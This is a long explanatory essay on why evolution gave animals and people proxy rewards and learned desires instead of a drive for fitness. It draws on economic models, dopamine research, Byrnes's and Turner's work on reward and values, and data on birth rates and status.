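Economists usually take people's preferences as given, but some have asked why people have preferences at all, when selection could have built animals that respond to each situation in a fixed way. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers an individual who must choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing several slot machines. If her utility function is based on the expected number of offspring, even a simple rule of thumb lets her adapt quickly, whatever the odds. A fixed response would work only for odds that her ancestors had faced many times.

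Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare evolution to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager. The manager knows what is happening today. The owner's knowledge of what has worked over the long run represents inherited tastes. For example, ancestors who liked a varied diet left more descendants, so that taste reflects information that no individual could gather in one life. The individual can see where the berries are this week. Using both the taste and her own knowledge of the area, she can eat well in a place that none of her ancestors visited.

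Robson and Robalino argue that an individual who valued offspring directly, and had to learn what produces them, would have too few offspring to learn from. In their example, option A gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B gives two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual who doesn't know these odds tries each option once, commits to whichever gave more, and tosses a coin if they tie. A gives more with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. They tie with probability 4/9, and half of those ties also lead to A, so she commits to A, the better option, only two times in three.

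An individual born with a liking for A always chooses it and has 5/3 offspring on average. The experimenter averages 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3, or 14/9. The difference is about 7 percent per generation. If it persisted, the ratio of individuals with the inborn liking to experimenters would roughly quadruple in twenty generations. The inborn liking spreads because A is better and has been for long enough for selection to favour it. If conditions changed and B became better, the experimenters would at least sometimes notice.

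Samuelson and Swinkels locate the problem in judgment. In their model, a person decides whether to take an option such as eating some food. Success, which might mean surviving to reproduce, is worth 1 to her and failure is worth 0. Selection may also attach a utility *y* to the act of eating itself. If δ is her estimate of how much eating changes her chance of success, she eats when

*y* + δ > 0

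She would maximize her fitness by eating whenever the true change is positive. If her estimates were flawless, *y* = 0 would achieve this, and she would eat only because she understood that eating helps. Samuelson and Swinkels show that when her estimates are flawed, some other value of *y* does better, except in special cases. They also explain why selection doesn't just correct the estimates. A mutation can easily make someone like carrots a little more, and if carrots help, the liking spreads, however complicated the chemistry. Building in knowledge of vitamin A would require a far more elaborate series of lucky changes.

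In an invented example, a woman finds a carcass near a rival's camp after years of plenty. She judges that eating from it would lower her chance of success by one percentage point, so δ = −0.01. But she has underestimated the risk of famine, and eating would raise her chance by two points. With *y* = 0 she leaves the meat, and with *y* = 0.03 she eats it. However, with *y* = 0.03 she would also go on a dangerous hunt that she correctly judges would lower her chance by two points.

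Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that temptation eases this conflict. Suppose eating is worth only 0.015 to her, but leaving food in front of her feels bad, at −0.015. At the carcass, the two feelings together still outweigh her judgment, and she eats. The hunt offers only the pleasure of eating, which isn't enough, so she stays home. This makes sense if people's beliefs about hunting were usually more reliable than their beliefs about famine, since they could observe the movements of game but might go many years without a famine. On this account, people who struggle to ignore a bowl of nuts on the table but easily leave the nuts in the cupboard have a useful design, not just one that modern life has made obsolete.

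The model also predicts where people should have no special desire. If someone likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it, a separate pleasure in courtship would add no selective advantage. The utility of an act makes up for the part of its evolutionary value that the person doesn't understand. A species that understood more would therefore have needed fewer such pleasures, or different ones. For an individual who fully understood the world, maximizing expected descendants would be strictly better than liking food and sex. This agrees with Sorg and colleagues' conjecture, although the economists' model involves a single choice with no learning.

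Rayo and Becker (2007) added a limit on feelings themselves by treating happiness as a measuring instrument with limited range and precision, which selection could adjust but not perfect. For example, a brain might be able to tell apart only 100 levels of happiness. If those levels have to cover harvests from 0 to 1,000 baskets, two fields whose harvests differ by less than ten baskets may feel the same. If every field within reach this year yields between 400 and 500 baskets, the brain can detect a difference of one basket by using all 100 levels for that interval. But 450 baskets then feels mediocre, though it would delight someone used to 100.

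Robson and Robalino reach a similar conclusion from the fact that nerve cells are noisy. They connect it with the "hedonic treadmill", people's tendency to return to roughly their usual level of satisfaction after their lives improve. If they are right, pleasure mainly ranks a person's current options, and its absolute level is a poor guide to her fitness or to how well she is meeting her own goals.

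### A forager who becomes too capable

In these models, limits explain why proxies exist. A separate problem arises when a creature that inherited a proxy becomes better at achieving it. Suppose a forager gets a reward of 1 per meal. Each of the first five meals in some period raises his fitness by 10, and each further meal lowers it by 4 because overeating harms him. He eats as many meals as he can find, so once he can find more than five, getting better at finding food lowers his fitness.

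| Meals he can find | Reward | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 7 | 7 | 42 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 |

Reward and fitness are perfectly correlated up to five meals. A forager who can find ten gets twice the reward of one who can find five, but his fitness is 30 instead of 50, no higher than that of a forager who can find three. The reward function and the surroundings are the same in every row, so greater ability alone was enough to break the correlation.

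A better reward function would give the forager 1 per meal up to five, and nothing or a penalty after that. But if none of the forager's ancestors ever found a sixth meal, those with this reward function did exactly as well as those without it, so selection could not favour it. Selection can correct a reward function only in situations that some individuals reach. If a few ancestors had sometimes found eight meals, a feeling of fullness could have spread, and their descendants would cope better with a sudden increase in ability.

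Greater ability causes this kind of failure only if the proxy stops tracking fitness at some point and the forager can now get past that point. If the land held only five meals, a brilliant forager would still eat five. He would also avoid the failure if fitness kept rising with every meal, because finding more food would always help him. A richer environment could take him past that point as easily as greater skill, since even someone who can't forage can get a tenth meal at a supermarket.

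A reward function therefore suits both an environment and a level of ability. When a creature becomes more capable, its reward function can fail because it still compensates for weaknesses the creature no longer has, as with a bird that regains its memory. It can also fail because the creature now reaches situations that played no part in shaping the reward. Whether a more intelligent person would notice either problem and care about it depends on what else she wants.

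### Where real brains may differ

All of these models simplify, and some of the simplifications matter for people.

The computer experiments tried thousands of reward functions and kept the best. Natural selection compares only the variants that mutation happens to produce, so it may settle on one that is merely better than its rivals. Singh and colleagues say their argument requires only that some reward functions do better than others, whether or not any is optimal. A particular human desire might still be a leftover or a side effect, even if it would have been useful in some model.

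Samuelson and Swinkels also assume that how well a choice turns out does not depend on how many other people make it. That is reasonable for eating carrots but not for seeking status, because the people in a village can't all outrank one another. As the example of the bushes and trees showed, traits that spread through competition can leave everybody worse off. When people compete, the best reward function for one of them depends on the reward functions of the others, so a search with a single learner can't find it.

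The models keep the learner fixed while adjusting its reward. Human ancestors' brains, however, grew and changed over millions of years, and their reward functions could change with them. This is some reason to expect that human reward functions already work across a range of abilities, though presumably not in minds far more capable than any human's so far.

In all the experiments, reward is a single number. Batali and Grundy note that in real animals the system for evaluating actions is spread over the nervous system, the senses and the chemistry of the body. Dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward, is only one component. Several partly independent systems could fail separately, so a person's hunger could mislead her in modern conditions while her fear of heights still protects her.

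Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a person who judges every kind of evidence by the same rule. They admit that this is unrealistic, and argue only that human judgment must be coarse compared with the variety of situations people face. But people can also learn from one another. A mother who has read about vitamins can feed her child better than her own experience would allow. The "limited understanding" that proxies make up for therefore depends partly on what her society knows, and that understanding can improve much faster than selection can alter her tastes.

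Some critics doubt this approach. The philosopher of economics Vromen (2003) argues in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson's scenarios neglect ideas and distinctions from other evolutionary work, and that including them somewhat changes the picture of human behaviour. But the case for proxies does not depend on people being the consistent maximizers of economic theory. The bird that benefited from a reward for something other than eating was forgetful, planned badly and believed false things about worms.

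## How the brain turns reward into desires and plans

The brain inherits a few judgments, such as that sweetness is good and burns are bad. It needs a way to turn these into desires for particular things and plans for getting them, such as a trip to a certain bakery on Saturday.

The inherited judgments, often called innate drives or primary rewards, cover more than food and injury. Watson and Platt review an experiment in which people came to value an arbitrary image after seeing it paired with an attractive face, just as they would if it had predicted food. In another experiment, part of the brain's reward circuitry became active when people punished a cheater at their own expense.

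Other inherited judgments can also change with the state of the body, as the liking for sweetness can. Yellow-eyed juncos, small songbirds, chose between a tray with a fixed number of seeds and a tray whose number varied around the same average. They preferred the fixed tray at 19°C, but preferred the variable one at 1°C, when the fixed amount no longer covered the energy they were burning.

### The reward prediction error

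Animals learn mainly from rewards that surprise them. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) illustrates this with an effect called blocking. If food regularly follows a light, a rat learns that the light predicts food. If a sound then accompanies the light and the same food follows, the rat's behaviour shows no sign of having learned anything about the sound. The rat already expected the food when it saw the light, so the food did not surprise it.

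The size of the surprise is the reward prediction error:

δ(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ*V̂*(*t* + 1) − *V̂*(*t*)

Here *t* counts the moments in a trial, and *r*(*t*) is the reward that arrives at moment *t*. *V̂*(*t*) is the animal's estimate of all the reward it will get from moment *t* to the end of the trial. γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward one moment away counts for 90 percent as much as an immediate one. The error, δ(*t*), is the reward the animal got, plus what it now expects, minus what it expected a moment ago.

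Suppose a light comes on at moment 1 and juice worth 1 arrives at moment 2, with γ at 0.9. An untrained monkey expects nothing, so the error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 0, or 1. The monkey then raises its estimate for moment 2 by a fraction of the error, say a tenth, to 0.1. On the next trial, the error at the juice falls to 0.9. A small error of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, also appears one moment earlier, so the estimate for the light starts to rise too. Over many trials, the estimates approach 1 for the juice and 0.9 for the light. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so its estimate before the light stays near zero, and the light now comes as a surprise, with an error of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

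| | Error when the light comes on | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 1 |
| After training | 0.81 | 0 |
| After training, but no juice comes | 0.81 | −1 |

Recordings from monkeys matched this pattern. The monkeys got a drop of juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Before training, most neurons that release dopamine fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired below their resting rate at exactly the time the juice would have come. Morsels of apple and drops of juice produced the same kind of burst, but puffs of air to the hand did not.

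In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the bursts cause learning, which the recordings alone could not show. They repeated the blocking experiment in rats, but activated the dopamine neurons when the expected sugar water arrived. The rats then learned about the cue they would normally have ignored.

The prediction-error formula is well supported for simple tasks with cues and rewards, but neuroscientists still dispute whether it describes dopamine in general. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) reports that some neurons in the striatum, one of the regions that receive dopamine, also signal prediction errors. Dabney and colleagues (2020) found that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how much reward they predict, so a middling reward is better than some predict and worse than others predict. Together, these neurons can represent a range of possible rewards instead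 of one average. Other researchers have found dopamine neurons that respond to movement or to unpleasant events. Jeong and colleagues (2022) argue that dopamine in mice better fits a different rule, in which the animal works backward from a reward to its probable cause.

The formula also takes *r*(*t*) as given. It explains how a light can come to matter to a monkey, but not why juice matters.

### Wanting and liking

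The monkeys presumably still enjoyed juice that no longer produced a dopamine burst, even though people often describe dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking, the pleasure of getting something, from wanting, the motivation to get it. He measures liking in rats from their facial expressions. Like human babies, rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter.

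Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains. These rats would starve beside a pile of food, but they still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths. Mutant mice with unusually high dopamine went after sweet food more eagerly than normal mice, without appearing to like it more. Wanting and liking usually go together, but a person can crave something that gives her little pleasure.

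In a 2013 experiment, Robinson and Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran up to it and nibbled it, even though they had not tasted the salty water again.

If the rats had stored only an estimate of how good or bad the lever was, as in the formula, they would have kept avoiding it until new experience changed the estimate. They must also have stored what the lever predicted and reevaluated that outcome based on what their bodies now needed.

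### A part that learns and a part that steers

In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, offers a theory of where this scoring happens. He divides the brain into a part that learns within a lifetime and a largely inherited part that steers it. The learning part includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume. Its outputs are useless at first but improve with experience. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It runs inherited responses, such as shivering, and sends the learning part signals that include reward. On this view, squirrels and humans have broadly similar learning machinery, but a squirrel's steering part rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards being respected.

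The theory explains why animals process the same sights twice. A dark shape expanding overhead often means a hawk, and mice have an inherited circuit that makes them run from it. That circuit can't rely on the visual cortex, because the cortex learns patterns from experience, and genes can't specify which neurons will represent hawks. So the brainstem has its own, cruder visual system. For the same reason, the steering part has no direct access to concepts such as debt or popularity, although people care about both.

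Byrnes proposes that the brain connects inherited rewards with such concepts by scoring thoughts. The cortex produces a thought, such as "I'll order a cake for next week". Hundreds or thousands of learned predictors then estimate what the thought will lead to, in terms the steering part can use: a sweet taste, a faster heartbeat, tears, or a good or bad outcome overall. The steering part combines these estimates with its own information about hunger, pain and illness to score the thought. A thought with a high score stays in mind and can lead to action, while one with a low score is replaced by another. If the cake later tastes better than predicted, the steering part corrects the predictors, and thoughts of that cake score higher in future.

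The predictors also learn that daydreams of cake sometimes lead to plans, and that plans often lead to cake. A workable plan therefore scores higher than a daydream, and placing the order scores higher still, so people tend to move from daydreaming to planning to acting. Someone with an upset stomach may find it unpleasant to order a cake for next week, even though she knows she will be well by then. Byrnes thinks she can still order it if a thought such as being a sensible person who plans for the future scores well enough.

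Some experiments support the idea that brains evaluate options before acting. Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded from rats that had paused at a fork in a maze, and found neural activity that represented first one path ahead and then the other. Watson and Platt describe monkeys that earned juice by looking at one of two lights. Before the monkeys received the cue to move, neurons in one part of the cortex signalled the value of each light, which was the size of the reward multiplied by the probability that the cue would point there. Neither experiment shows that the brainstem or hypothalamus makes the final evaluation.

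Neuroscientists have good evidence that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain inherited circuits for hunger, aggression and parenting, and that much of the cortex's content comes from experience. Byrnes conjectures that a sharp border separates the two parts and that many predictors score thoughts. He presents both ideas as his own beliefs rather than as a consensus. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his work "a remarkable synthesis", but its author was likely to be sympathetic, having already proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialized training signals.

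### Two gaps

What the brain rewards differs both from what promotes fitness and from what a person values. Diet soda is an example of the first difference, because the brain rewards its sweetness even though it isn't nourishing.

People can value things that will never reward their brains. For example, a novelist may want people to read her books after she dies, though her brain will get no reward from those readers. Imagining them may please her now, but she would probably refuse a drug that gave her the same pleasure if taking it meant that someone would burn her manuscripts.

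In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI researcher Alex Turner explains how reward can produce values that are not about reward. Turner's example is someone who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The pizza tastes good, and the resulting reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". Those thoughts are about friends and pizza. Reward would strengthen a desire for reward itself mainly if the person had been thinking something like "this will activate my reward circuitry", which few people think when they go out for pizza.

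Some mathematical results guarantee that a learning program will eventually get as much reward as possible, but Turner points out that they rely on conditions no living creature meets. Typically, the program has to learn the value of every option, however remote. A person who learned that way would eventually cross the world to take cocaine. Real people can avoid ever trying it, and many do because of values they already have. Someone who loves her dogs can foresee that she would stop looking after them if she spent her life stimulating her own reward system.

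Turner also points out that evolution selected people for fitness without producing people who pursue it, so training a mind with reward need not produce a mind that pursues reward. The example shows that such training won't always produce a reward-seeking mind, but not how often it would.

People do care about pleasure to some extent. Turner guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" learning methods, which strengthen successful behaviour without predicting its consequences. Critics reply that people often predict consequences, so they can discover what gives them reward and plan to get more of it. Turner's argument is convincing against the claim that people must be reward maximizers, but it does not show how much of what a particular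 person does is done to feel good.

Byrnes and Turner also differ over what sustains a value. Turner emphasizes habits of thought built by past rewards. Byrnes argues that a value also needs continuing support, because a thought lasts only while the steering part scores it well. He argues that a hunger striker's wish for freedom ultimately depends on innate drives, just as her hunger does. If he is right, changing someone's reward function could weaken values she formed long ago, even if she kept all her memories and beliefs.

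### How much of human value is inherited

Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into shard theory. A shard is a learned piece of motivation that becomes active in particular circumstances, such as an urge to give comfort when a child is crying nearby. According to the theory, people inherit fairly simple reward circuitry and develop many shards as it shapes their learning over a lifetime. The genes couldn't directly make people fear death, for example, because each brain learns the concept of death for itself and stores it in a place that the genes don't fix in advance.

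Critics from evolutionary psychology objected that shard theory resembled the old idea of the mind as a blank slate. They argued that genes build hearts and retinas without access to finished ones. Pope replied that the difficulty is specific to learned concepts. A gene can help build an eye because eyes develop in much the same way in everyone, but an inherited circuit that responds to thoughts of death has to connect with a concept that did not exist when the circuit formed.

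Pope also argued from the size of the genome, which has about three billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes of information. The brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, so the genome cannot specify each one separately. But a short set of instructions can produce a large, regular structure, and Tooby and Cosmides have argued that genes rely on stable features of the world, such as gravity, to complete the design. The genome is therefore too small for people to inherit a large body of detailed knowledge, but they could still inherit many motives.

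The critics' main evidence came from twin studies. If identical twins are more alike in a trait than fraternal twins, researchers usually attribute the extra resemblance to genes. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined studies of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins and found an average heritability of 49 percent. For political values, the figure is about 40 percent. Growing up in the same family usually explains little of the remaining variation. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of twin studies of values, discusses a possible conflict between such findings and theories about how people pass on values.

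These results are strong evidence against the idea that parents write values onto blank minds, but they hardly distinguish shard theory from its rivals. Pope said he himself would have guessed a heritability of about 50 percent, because people can inherit different reward circuitry. He noted that breeders were able to select foxes for tameness, which suggests that foxes already had inherited differences in reward circuitry.

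People can also learn a value that is nevertheless heritable, because heritability measures how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences, not how each person came to hold the value. A woman who inherits a strong taste for novelty may travel widely, make friends abroad and come to support open borders. Her identical twin, with the same taste, might do much the same in another town. A twin study would count this resemblance as genetic, even though no gene for open borders is involved.

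Twin studies in one country also can't show how much its culture matters, because that culture affects everyone in the study. Identical twins raised in a warrior society might both be among its gentlest members and still admire killing more than most Swedes do.

People probably inherit a reward function that varies from person to person, and learn most of the particular things they value. It is not settled how detailed that function is. It might contain a specific drive for justice, for instance, or only simpler social rewards from which people learn to care about justice.

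### Wanting to be admired

The wish to be admired involves all four layers of a person's motivation: the reward function, the learning process, learned desires and reflection. For example, a thirteen-year-old boy might look up to a seventeen-year-old neighbour who skateboards and wears baggy jeans.

Byrnes, in *Social drives 2* (2025), proposes that most people inherit an "Approval Reward" as part of their reward function. It makes them feel good when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, seems to approve of them, and bad when that person seems to disapprove. The boy enjoys the neighbour's grin for this reason. Experiments in which smiling faces activate reward regions are consistent with the idea, but Byrnes admits that some of the neurons he thinks are responsible have not been found.

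The learning process changes the boy's predictions and habits in response to reward. The first time he lands a jump and the neighbour grins, the grin surprises him, and whatever he was just doing and thinking becomes more attractive. Once he expects the grin, he learns less from it, but picking up the board now feels good. He can also learn when nobody is watching, because imagining approval gives a faint version of the same reward. Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and thinks people call the resulting feeling pride.

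His learned desires now include skating well, owning baggy jeans and having the neighbour think he is brave. The same reward function would have given him different desires if his idol had been a violinist. Thirteen-year-olds often copy seventeen-year-olds while ignoring, or deliberately defying, forty-year-olds, so the opinions that shape their desires come from a fairly small group. Some of these desires may outlast their origin, and he may still enjoy skating at thirty, long after losing touch with the neighbour.

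Reflection is the capacity to think about one's own desires, approve of some, reject others and act on the result. Byrnes argues that admiration influences this too, because thinking about oneself tends to involve thinking about how one looks to others. He imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire outdoor life, she will probably think walking is what she really wants and complain that she skipped it because she is "addicted to this dumb book". If her friends are bookish, she will complain that restlessness kept her from reading. Her two motives are the same in both cases, but her friends affect which one she supports with willpower and which she would strengthen if she could change herself with drugs or therapy.

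Reflection, then, is influenced by the other layers, including the desires it is used to evaluate. A man who decides that vanity is shallow may have reasoned his way to that conclusion, but if his friends admire modesty, his desire to be admired would also have helped persuade him to reject that desire.

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes that people inherit mental machinery specialized for social rules, and argues that cultural evolution explains the evidence better. Byrnes's proposal is partly compatible with this, since the reward he describes would respond to other people's feelings, and the boy would have to learn which rules please them. But if Heyes is right, some social motivation that looks inherited might come from upbringing.

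Byrnes suggests that many sociopaths get little or no pleasure from approval, so they have no reason to avoid being pitied when pity is useful. He knew a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well, and says they understood the world and themselves. Two or so acquaintances are weak evidence, but if the observation holds generally, a person can think clearly and plan well without one of the most common human motives.

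## How closely human motives track fitness today

A motive can stop tracking fitness because people no longer act on it, or because acting on it no longer leads to descendants. A falling birth rate could come from either, so this section covers birth rates first and then particular motives.

### Small families

The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women worldwide have about 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself without immigration. In the European Union the 2024 figure was 1.34, the lowest since the series began in 2001 (The Brussels Times, *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge*, 2026). Mann's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026) reports that the American birth rate is also the lowest on record, though it would have fallen further if women over thirty were not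 having more children than before. The American rate is 53 births per 1,000 women, according to KFBK News Radio's *U.S. Fertility Rate Hits Record Low* (2026).

Fitness is relative to rivals, so these figures do not mean that Europeans and Americans have low fitness. But most people in rich countries have fewer children than they could raise, and someone maximizing descendants would do that only if a small family led to more descendants in later generations. Some biologists have suggested that it does, because parents with two children can spend more on each, and richer, better-educated children might produce more grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

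*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested this idea on 13,672 people born in a Swedish hospital between 1915 and 1929, using registers that list their descendants up to 2009. People from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more. They were also much more likely to go to university, and they earned more. Their grandchildren had weaker versions of these advantages.

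The advantages did not lead to more descendants. To measure long-run fitness, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each of a person's living descendants would have, multiplied that number by the descendant's relatedness to the person, and added up the results. For example, a granddaughter who could expect 1.6 more children would add a quarter of 1.6, or 0.4. Fitness measured this way rose in nearly a straight line with the number of children a person had, without leveling off even in the largest families. The average person in the group had 1.7 children, far below the number that would have maximized descendants.

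The study is observational and covers one group of people in one country with a generous welfare state. Healthier people may have had both more children and more grandchildren, which would hide some of the disadvantage of a large family. Still, the hidden disadvantage would have to be very large for two children to be the best number.

Goodman and colleagues think their results fit an explanation by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan. He proposed that people evolved to seek wealth and status, and to have fewer children when more would interfere with that, because wealth and status used to predict whether children survived and had children themselves. In rich countries, nearly all children now survive and few adults are too poor to reproduce, but in his view parents still limit their families for the sake of wealth and status. Other explanations put more weight on contraception or on people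 copying one another. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several explanations and describes the main theoretical questions as unresolved.

### Contraception and gamete donation

Even a woman who cared only about fitness would sometimes use contraception, because another pregnancy might endanger a baby she was still nursing or come in a year when she couldn't feed the children she had. She would stop using it once another child would increase her fitness overall, and the Swedish results suggest that for most people a third child would.

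Most couples use contraception for reasons other than increasing their fitness, probably because their pleasure in sex does not depend on whether conception is possible. Before reliable contraception, the desire for sex and attachment to babies once they were born would together have produced plenty of children, planned or not. Now the number of children depends much more on how strongly people want them compared with everything else they want. People do want children, but there may never have been much selection pressure to make that desire strong enough to produce plenty of children by itself.

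The gap between human motives and fitness is familiar enough to affect how scientists work. According to *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes*, researchers studying men in industrial countries often count sexual partners instead of children, because they assume that men with more partners had more children in ancestral conditions.

Donating sperm or eggs is a cleaner test, because donors don't have to raise the children. dynomight mentions a Dutch sperm donor who may have 1,000 children, several hundred times as many as the average man. If men wanted to maximize fitness, they would compete to donate, and sperm banks could charge donors instead of paying them. Limited demand for donor sperm and many countries' caps on families per donor would keep some men from succeeding, but they don't explain why most men never apply. Donating eggs requires hormone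 injections and a minor operation, but is still much less demanding than pregnancy and eighteen years of child-rearing.

Sperm donation offers almost nothing that the human reward function responds to. It involves no sex with a partner and no baby to hold, and few people admire a man for it. Men can understand that donating would spread their genes and still feel no desire to do it.

Adoption is the reverse case. A couple who adopt an unrelated child take on nearly all the work of parenthood and pass on no genes through that child. The red squirrels that adopted orphans took in only kin, but many people will love any child they raise. Nate Soares makes a similar point when he says he expects parents would still care about their children if the children somehow gave up their DNA. He also imagines an offer to replace someone's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating device that is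 better at finding safe places with plenty of food, and to adjust the person's attractiveness to mates to make up for any loss. A fitness maximizer would accept, but Soares would refuse, and presumably so would most people.

### The choice of subgoals and the hold they have

In dynomight's view, asking whether evolution "failed" combines two questions. The first is how well the subgoals people ended up with, such as food and friendship, track fitness, and the second is how firmly people still hold those subgoals now that their surroundings have changed. dynomight took seven subgoals from a 2010 paper by Kenrick and colleagues and scored how strongly modern people pursue each one compared with their ancestors. dynomight describes these subjective scores as made up.

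| Subgoal | dynomight's subjective score out of 10 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily needs | 9.5 | People still avoid hunger and cold, but many eat badly |
| Safety | 9 | People avoid violence and drowning, but are careless about traffic |
| Friends and family | 6 | Most adults could have more friends with moderate effort |
| Status | 10 | No visible loss of interest |
| Finding a mate | 8 | Technology has provided some substitutes |
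| Keeping a mate | 8 | Very uncertain, as divorce has fallen since the 1980s |
| Parenting | 7 | People go through hard fertility treatments, but birth rates are falling |

The average is 8.2. Nobody measured how much people in the Pleistocene wanted friends, so I don't think the difference between an 8 and a 9 is meaningful.

Another risk is choosing subgoals because people still have them. dynomight's example is watching short videos on a phone, which modern people do with great dedication but which isn't evidence of whether selection can produce lasting goals. Restricting the list to goals that plausibly mattered for reproduction in the past reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Psychologists drew up such lists by studying modern people, so a goal that had faded completely might not appear on them.

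The rough pattern is still plausible. People hold most of these subgoals firmly, but pursuing them misses some very large opportunities to reproduce. dynomight attributes people's neglect of gamete donation to which subgoals they have, but thinks low birth rates may have more to do with how weakly people hold the subgoal of parenting, because people who cared more about it could have more children.

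How much fitness each subgoal still brings is a separate matter, and the answers differ a good deal.

People still need food to have children, but hardly anyone in a rich country is so short of it that a stronger appetite would help. Genetic evidence suggests that the value of storing fat began to change long before supermarkets existed. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people. Over the last ten thousand years, the average genetic score for body fat, based on the variants that predict it today, fell by about one standard deviation. The same variants may have had other effects in the past, so selection may have been acting on something else.

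Surviving to the age when people have children still matters a great deal for fitness, but nearly everyone in rich countries now does, so extra caution adds little. A man of seventy who looks both ways before crossing the road protects a life he values, but his survival hardly affects his fitness unless he is helping to raise his grandchildren.

Sex still motivates people strongly, and it still precedes nearly all births, but having more of it no longer means having more children.

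Wanting children is probably the motive that tracks fitness best today. In the Swedish data, the number of children a person had correlated at 0.84 with estimated long-run fitness, so anyone whose wish for children leads to another child very likely increases their fitness. People also seem unusually unwilling to accept substitutes for having children. One dynomight reader's impression is that most people would happily eat a zero-calorie chocolate, or take a pill that gave them the sensations of sex, but would find it deeply wrong to take a pill for the feelings of parenthood without a child. The trouble people take over egg freezing and fertility treatment is consistent with that impression.

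dynomight suspects that birth rates would be even lower if fewer people had been raised to value having children.

### Status

von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men’s status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, combined 288 results from 46 studies, mostly to find out whether status mattered less among foragers, who tend to be egalitarian. They counted physical strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence as forms of status. Reproductive success included the number of wives or affairs, births and surviving children.

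Higher-status men did better, with an average correlation of 0.19 (95 percent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31). The correlation was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for horticulturalists, 0.18 for farmers and 0.29 for herders, though only 15 results came from herders. The advantage was nearly the same whichever kind of status the researchers measured, such as strength or wealth.

A correlation of 0.19 means status accounts for less than 4 percent of the differences between men in reproductive success. Among other male primates, the correlation between rank and mating success is 0.80. Part of that gap could arise because the two correlations measure different outcomes, but human status correlates with mating success alone at only about 0.20 in societies that allow several wives and 0.13 in those that don't. Even a weak advantage can shape a species over thousands of generations if the traits behind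 it are partly inherited, so the result fits the idea that selection favoured wanting status. The result can't confirm that idea, because foragers alive today may differ from Pleistocene ones. The study also covers only men.

In industrial societies, wealth and status don't consistently go with having more children. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* notes that they often do in small-scale societies, while many studies of people who depend on markets find no connection or a negative one. The pattern can also differ by sex. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) covers Estonians born between 1925 and 1977. Women with only primary education had the most children throughout, about 0.4 more on average than women with degrees. Among men born since the 1950s, those with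 degrees generally had the most. The population register misses some fathers, and if it mostly misses poorly educated ones, the advantage for educated men is smaller than it looks.

So people still want status, though its effect on fitness has become unreliable. Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, thinks the persistence of this desire deserves more attention. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Tyre points out that the marks of status vary enormously between cultures, yet people everywhere learn to recognize them. They then spend decades pursuing status through careers that had no counterpart in the ancestral environment, such as becoming a respected chemist. Contraception lets people satisfy their desire for sex without having children, but Tyre sees no similar failure with status.

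The essay drew a lot of criticism, including the objection that "status" is vague enough to count almost anything as success. People put great effort into improving their characters in video games, or into following a famous singer, with little benefit to themselves. A critic could count these as status-seeking and conclude that the motive survived, or could equally count them as the motive misfiring. Inclusive fitness, by contrast, is precise, so failures to pursue it are easy to spot.

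Another reader argued that genes make humans seek certain things, which people then labeled "human status", rather than status itself. He had learned that grooming is a mark of status in some primates but felt no new wish to be groomed. I find this persuasive against the claim that people pursue status in general, but they may or may not pursue human status as a single goal.

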